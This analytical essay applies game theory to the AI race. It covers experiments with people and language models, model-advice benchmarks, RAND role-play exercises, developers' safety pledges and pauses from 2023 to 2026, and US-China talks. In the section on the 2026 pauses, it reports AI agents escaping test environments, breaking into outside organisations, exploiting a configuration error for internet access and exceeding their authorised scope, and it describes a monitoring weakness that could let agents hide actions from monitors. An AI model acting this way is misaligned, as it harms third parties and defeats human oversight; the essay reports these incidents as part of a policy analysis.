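A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could still open a wide gap before anyone caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their points is conclusive, but add that the winner could dominate only if it kept control of its systems, which becomes harder the faster those systems improve. Fearon has doubts because he thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to track nuclear-armed submarines or build a perfect missile shield, even if the side making those attempts had superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states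 quick to shoot in a crisis.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these doubts change the payoffs in a series of tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. They first reduce P to 1 because a race is so dangerous, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They then reduce T to 3, the same as R, because winning may not bring domination.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing and restraint now score the same against a state that holds back, but against a state that races, racing scores 1 and restraint scores 0. A government with even slight doubts about whether its rival will hold back should therefore race.

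The paper's argument supports further changes to the payoffs that would strengthen its case. A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so T should fall again, perhaps to 2. That makes the game a stag hunt in which a state needs to be 50 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate before it does so itself. If the winner can't dominate the loser, S should rise too. At S = 0.5, the required confidence falls to 33 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to focus on the ranking of the payoffs rather than their values.

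Doubts about domination also weaken part of the case in *The Manhattan Trap*, since a rival who doesn't expect to be dominated has less reason to start a war. But they weaken the case for the United States racing too, because that case depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. The prospect of that advantage creates the danger of a preventive attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and in July 2025 they saw no real race to AGI under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models for anyone to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still doubted that there was a real race, noting that Washington had allowed Nvidia to ship its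 H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States.

Such stories can start the race in a stag hunt, but they would make little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because both states would race anyway. If American talk of winning lowers Beijing's confidence in American restraint from 70 to 60 per cent, that confidence falls below the 64 per cent threshold in the RAND game, even though neither country's payoffs have changed.

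## Experiments in which people and AI models play an AI race

Researchers cannot easily tell how one government's racing affects another's choices, but they can put people in a similar position and record what they do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research. Each played the role of a company racing against one other company. Some failed a comprehension test or ran out of time, and 340 finished.

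In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

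Playing Unsafe also raised the risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything it had earned in the race, including the prize. A player who came second faced no such risk. The risk was a maximum, fixed for each pair at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

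After each round, the players saw each other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. This gave them better information than arms inspectors have, but they had no way to make an agreement.

### A deadlock in each round, but not over the whole race

In a single round, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. This is a deadlock, so if these rounds were the whole game, neither player would want a safety agreement.

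The prize and the setback change that. If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, each expects half the prize (50 units) plus 9 × 1, or 59. If both choose Unsafe in all nine, each expects 50 + 9 × 2, or 68, but keeps it only if there is no setback. With a maximum risk of m, the expected payoff is therefore 68(1 − m), which is less than 59 once m is above about 13 per cent.

A player who races alone wins the whole prize and has an expected payoff of (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − m), or 121.6(1 − m). The other player gets 9 × 0.6, or 5.4. The table gives these payoffs for the three treatments and for a 30 per cent risk, a case nobody played. The last column gives the average share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

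| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

With only these two strategies, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent. None of the three treatments falls in that range. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player should always play Safe if it is at least 68 per cent confident that its rival will too, and at 90 per cent, 3 per cent confidence is enough.

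But the players could change their choice every round, which brings back the temptation to cheat. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99, while the rival gets 8.6. This resembles the tie in "Racing to the Precipice", where the smallest cut in safety decides the winner.

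Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe (tit-for-tat) and one with Unsafe. With these strategies available, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any treatment. At 10 and 60 per cent, the players end up racing in every equilibrium, though at 60 per cent both would do better if both stayed safe. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player facing a constant racer stays half a step behind and so never risks a setback. Over nine rounds it earns 16.6, while the winning racer's expected payoff is only 11.8.

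### What the players did

On this theory, nearly everyone should race when the risk is 60 per cent and almost nobody should when it is 90 per cent. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at the higher risk, but this was wrong. They had also expected people's taste for risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not. People played Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 per cent treatment, which the researchers added later.

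After their main predictions failed, the researchers looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. The clearest was that people matched their rivals. In one of their models, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This fits earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which many people play something like tit-for-tat. The pattern is moderately good news for an agreement between rivals who can watch each other, because people who match their rivals also hold back when their rivals do.

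The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each further step behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first move. The pattern also did not appear among players who had just played Unsafe themselves. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effects of the rival's last move and of falling behind both narrowly missed statistical significance.

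Playing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so habitual racers tend to be in the lead. This could hide a real tendency for players who are behind to gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han say their results are associations and do not show that one move caused the next. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would be a better test.

Unlike a government, these players were individuals, mostly in their twenties and thirties, playing an anonymous stranger for a couple of pounds, with no advisers or voters to answer to. Still, the experiment shows that a race can persist among people with no particular liking for risk, even when the danger is large and everyone can see it.

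### When the loser also pays for an accident

In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk and won. A state's AI project can fail in that way, for example if an accident ruins its own systems. But the two-country model from RAND includes dangers that would harm the rival as well.

Suppose a setback to the winner also wiped out the loser's earnings, and a single draw after a tie decided whether both players kept theirs. For players who never change their choice, only S would change, from 5.4 to 5.4(1 − m). T, R and P would stay the same because anyone who races alone or ties already bears the full risk.

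At a maximum risk of 95 per cent, a player whose rival always races gets a payoff of 5.4 by playing Safe and 3.4 by racing if the risk is private. If the risk is shared, playing Safe yields only 0.27, and racing is the better choice. Safe is better whatever the rival does once the maximum risk exceeds about 92 per cent, but only when the risk is private. No level of shared risk has this effect, because staying out of the race no longer protects anyone.

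A disaster that hurts everyone would also make second place less attractive. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the tit-for-tat player who trailed a constant racer and earned 16.6 would then expect only 1.7, and could get 6.8 by racing from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han's results may therefore understate the pressure to race when the risk is shared. But people might be more careful if a mistake would also ruin the person they were playing. The experiment can't settle this, and Fernández Domingos and Han list the focus on private risk among its limitations.

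### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, tested large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on a version of the game. Two copies of the same model played each other, with the same payoffs and the same three levels of risk. The table shows how often people and six of the seven models played Unsafe in the first five rounds, and what best predicted their later moves.

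| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it does not play like a person. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was only weakly related to the model's choices. People also differed far more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play and found human games in every pattern, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

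Claude Opus 5 was the exception. It played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90, and its overall rate of 33 per cent implies that it mostly played Safe at 60 per cent too. Two players who both follow this pattern do better at every level of risk than if both made the opposite choice. At 10 per cent, they get 61.2 by both playing Unsafe instead of 59 by both playing Safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, they get 59 by both playing Safe instead of 27.2 and 6.8 by both playing Unsafe. People did much worse. But Claude was playing a copy of itself, which is much easier to trust than a foreign government, so its success is little evidence of how it would do against a rival that reasons differently.

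Pham and colleagues gave some of the models a short description of their company's executive, varying the executive's appetite for risk across six levels. Going from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference. A language model's choices in this game therefore depend partly on how it is prompted.

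It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understood the game.

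### Asking a language model for advice

Governments may ask language models for advice, even though the models can't stand in for presidents. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each built on one of six simple games, and asked 15 models to recommend an action. In one scenario, which has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister and a rival state must each choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration.

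Across all 490 prisoner's dilemmas, many of which are disputes that do not involve states, the models advised both sides to cooperate 47 per cent of the time. The rate of mutual cooperation varied widely, from 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 59 per cent for GPT-5.2, 8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In these tests, too, the same model advised both sides. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results across the benchmark were 6 points worse on average, mostly at the expense of the most cooperative models. A minister advised by Claude would often have received the sucker's payoff against a rival advised by Grok.

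The models seem to have responded to the story at least as much as to the payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. A defence ministry that reduced its problem to a payoff table before consulting a model might get more aggressive advice than one that described the danger in words.

The models cooperated in 57 per cent of stag hunts, only 10 percentage points more than in prisoner's dilemmas, although in theory cooperation should be much easier in a stag hunt. Some models cooperated less in stag hunts, with GPT-5.2 falling from 59 to 31 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 from 98 to 70. One possible reason is that defecting is the cautious choice in a stag hunt, since it avoids the sucker's payoff. If the AI race is a stag hunt, a very cautious adviser could therefore recommend racing.

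Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to all six games and tested six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points, whereas binding contracts raised it by only 3. In games of chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages, because the models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. The mediator was only a paragraph in the prompt, which told the models to trust it, whereas the United States and China would have to find a mediator they both trusted.

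### Officials in a crisis room

RAND has used role-play to study how a government might reach such a decision. RAND says participants in its "Day After AGI" exercises act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots".

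The scenario opens with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American AI company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. The first part resembles Altman's reported 2017 claim about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", but in the scenario the warning comes from the intelligence agencies.

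Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. In the terms of the RAND model, they disagreed about how much more first place is worth than second, and about the size of the shared cost. Participants who had read the same briefing could therefore reason correctly and still recommend opposite policies.

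The exercises don't show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. Nobody assigned the beliefs at random, and people who already favoured confronting China may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage. China was also part of the script and had no team, so participants who wanted an understanding with Beijing never had to find out whether it would agree to one. Rich Girven of RAND says the purpose of the series is "not prediction but preparedness".

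One advantage of role-play over the online race is that some participants may have done similar work. Under the same title, *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a later exercise in the series that drew its 119 participants from senior officials, analysts and subject experts. Such people know what a president can order and how long it takes. But they also know that nothing they say in the exercise will lose anyone an election or a war, which may make both bold and conciliatory proposals easier.

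The participants in "Two Moonshots" wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself, both China's 12-month timetable and the American company's announcement that it had reached AGI. They also wanted it to be able to establish quickly whether coming first would bring a lasting advantage. But the aggressive response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, so the officials most convinced that coming first mattered would have left the least time to test that belief.

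## Developers' promises to hold back, 2023 to 2026

AI developers face a similar choice, with billions of dollars at stake instead of a couple of pounds. If they are in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, we would expect no company to hold back alone, and any company that had promised to do so to drop the promise once it became expensive to keep. Their record from 2023 to 2026 fits the prediction about dropped promises better than the prediction that no company would hold back alone.

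### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

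Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), a post on an independent blog, cites the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up "less safe".

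This is what a prisoner's dilemma predicts, but a stag hunt predicts it too, because a company that holds back alone gets the worst payoff in both. The two games differ in whether Anthropic would hold back if its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and it now presents several as recommendations for the whole industry. Those are the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. But Anthropic can state them without giving anything up, and its rivals haven't tested them by pausing first.

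In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It had expected tests to show when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing them doesn't show whether the risk is high or low. Longer laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in. The highest safety levels would also have required protection against the best state hackers, which RAND considers "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would have had the same problems, but it could have waited until it solved them, as the pledge required.

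Anthropic rewrote its policy before the pledge had forced it to stop. It had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, but had not yet reached the levels it doubted it could meet alone. Players in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma similarly abandon cooperation early when they foresee that it will fail at the end.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic insider replies that the policy always let the company revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. That would make the pledge closer to tit-for-tat than to unconditional restraint. But the insider also concedes that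 it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and rivals can't respond to a conditional offer if they don't know it is conditional.

The policy had some influence. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require something like them. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic did, however, give up the commitment that could have made it fall behind its competitors.

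Anthropic replaced its earlier promise with a narrower one. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new promise is easier to believe than the old one because a leader risks less by being cautious. But it offers no protection in a close race, which is the most dangerous case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

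### One supplier's refusal

Anthropic was penalised for a different commitment in early 2026. It refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that can keep a company out of defence work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging the two companies to resist. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon.

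An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard for suppliers to refuse together. Suppose two suppliers dislike a military use of AI so much that each loses 5 if it goes ahead, whoever provides it. The contract is worth 4, which they split if both accept. A company that accepts alone gets −1, one that refuses alone gets −5, and each gets −3 if both accept. If both refuse, each gets 0, so the game is a stag hunt and neither gains by accepting when the other refuses. Now suppose the government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that refuses. If both refuse, each now gets −2, which is worse than the −1 from accepting alone, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The government is playing its suppliers off against each other, as OpenAI's countries plan would have done with governments.

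Anthropic's refusal may have changed what the Pentagon obtained, depending on the terms OpenAI accepted. If those terms allow both uses that Anthropic ruled out, the refusal changed only which company the Pentagon paid. If OpenAI secured similar limits, Anthropic's example and the employees' letter may have helped it negotiate them.

The government still had some help from Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had objected to two uses of its models, not to military or intelligence work in general.

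### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also slowed their own work in 2026, which no company in a one-round prisoner's dilemma should do. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (TIME, 2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

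Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

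| Company and month | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for the release of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models | 11 days |
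| OpenAI, September | October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

The first four pauses followed the companies' own incidents or tests. A company whose agents break into other people's computers could face lawsuits, lose customers or damage its own systems, so it has a selfish reason to stop and fix the fault. Such private risks can make restraint the better choice whatever a rival does. The pauses show that developers will hold back alone when they expect continuing to hurt them, but they are weaker evidence of how developers would handle dangers that would fall mainly on others.

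Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint for its own sake. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. The company may still have acted partly out of self-interest, since better security makes a valuable model harder to steal.

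Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it, and an 11-day pause about an eighth. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases fit the prediction that a rival will continue while others wait, although a company can release models it finished training long before.

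OpenAI also kept releasing models. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. That week its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported.

Rivals would also find it hard to match pauses like these, because they can't easily see them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. For 22 days, twice the length of the pause itself, a competitor relying on that announcement could have believed that OpenAI was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint collapses when the delay in detecting a rival's progress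 is long enough.

Outside inspection has been only a partial remedy. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### A letter, an essay and an accord

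On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and soon passed 1,200. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted those tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but it did not commit either company to slow down.

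The signers said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer slowing down together, but any company that slowed alone would risk defeat. That description fits a stag hunt just as well, because it leaves open whether a company would still race if all the others slowed down.

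Amodei made a more definite offer on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to giving evaluators this access. The other proposals required action by other companies or governments.

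Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned Meta's own decision to delay a model. There would be no dilemma to solve if companies could be relied on to delay dangerous models by themselves, but Meta's example doesn't show that they will do so when a delay would lose them their position.

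On 29 September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. They would do this "regardless of whether this is required", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it created no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* found no common auditor or testing method in it, so each company can choose its own. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,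 Basu (2026) of Axios summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four controls limits how fast the companies can develop AI.

On 30 November, Amodei went further. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new, more capable model help develop its successors, although the model can do safety work in the meantime. He wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

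| Document | What companies promised to do regardless | What they left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | An international effort to build tools for pacing |
| Amodei's first essay and Altman's reply, September | Admit outside evaluators | Limits on speed, at home and abroad |
| White House accord, September | Controls, audits and board oversight | Possible laws later |
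| Amodei's second essay, November | A 14-day wait and a delay to Anthropic's next model | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |

Until November, the companies' unconditional promises were about oversight, while their limits on speed depended on what others did. Anthropic will accept a 14-day wait alone but says it would accept one four to six times as long if its competitors had to do the same, which suggests how much rivals' behaviour matters. The two-choice games can't represent this difference. In a model where companies choose how much safety to give up, such as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a company may take some precautions alone and still be far less careful than it would be under an agreement.

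Developers have already fallen a little short of their promise about evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic had begun working with them. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving them the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic is also paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. With that much money at stake, Accenture may hesitate to report something that embarrasses Anthropic.

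### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies, unlike states, can usually rely on a court to enforce their agreements, but an agreement to slow down may be an exception. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they supply, so a court might punish the companies instead of enforcing the agreement. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that even working together on safety could attract regulators' scrutiny. Anthropic has asked those regulators what they would permit.

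Fear of prosecution can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the first section's stag hunt, the payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for defecting alone. If companies that slow down together each expect to lose 1.5 in fines and legal costs, the payoff for mutual cooperation falls to 1.5, below the payoff for defecting alone.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, described four versions. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. The second and third carry the most risk because they depend on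 agreements between competitors.

This helps explain why companies that want a joint slowdown keep asking the government for help. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay sought an antitrust waiver. He also argued for regulating all frontier companies in the United States, because regulation would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

The American Conservative calls the likely result a cartel that would protect Anthropic from newcomers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A joint slowdown benefits the leader more than its rivals because it preserves the lead, so self-interest could explain Anthropic's support even if the danger were small. Self-interest explains less well why Altman and Musk agreed, although they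 gave up little by doing so.

Companies' responses to proposed laws that would bind them all are a more revealing test, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that restrains its rivals equally. But according to Axios, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI may have objected to the bills' details or to having different rules in every state, but a company that simply preferred an unrestricted race would also have opposed them.

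### China as a reason not to stop

Even a law that bound every American developer would not bind Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic makes a related argument in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. It says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but Chinese developers are "not far behind" in model intelligence. It insists that democracies must lead.

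In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. Only the first reason would disappear if China stopped too, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, China is the main obstacle, and a verified treaty could overcome that obstacle. If he would not, he prefers continued development to a pause by everyone, which game theorists call a deadlock, although he might still want an agreement to go more slowly.

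The American lead also limits how long a slowdown at home can last. Amodei estimates that the lead is no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If all American developers lost six weeks together, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it, but none would fall behind another. mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that the United States might be able to pace AI progress alone, assuming no other country can produce a frontier model. thezvi also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows. If they are right, the United States could begin a slowdown without China's consent.

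Amodei wants to preserve the United States' lead with export controls on chips. The New Indian Express article objects that he is asking the country to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Using Roussel and colleagues' model, it treats his plan as a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, and argues that the race ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

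The earlier example from that model only partly supports the objection. With a capability gap of 0.2 and catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster was almost 6 per cent. Doubling the gap to 0.4 cuts it to about 1 per cent, because the laggard is much less likely to win. But the laggard still races. To stop, it would have to consider catastrophe at least 4.1 times as bad as winning is good, up from 3.6 at the original gap. In this model, export controls reduce the danger from a racing China but make it slightly harder to persuade China to stop.

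## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Bessent has predicted that the Chinese "won't pause," but there is no public sign that Washington has tested this by asking them. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent says that Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. The governments did not agree to limit how fast or how far either country develops AI.

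### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to China's State Council, the two sides exchanged views on risks, and China said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while the United States treated them as a specialised matter of national security. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Geneva meeting stalled and recommends pairing senior officials with technical experts.

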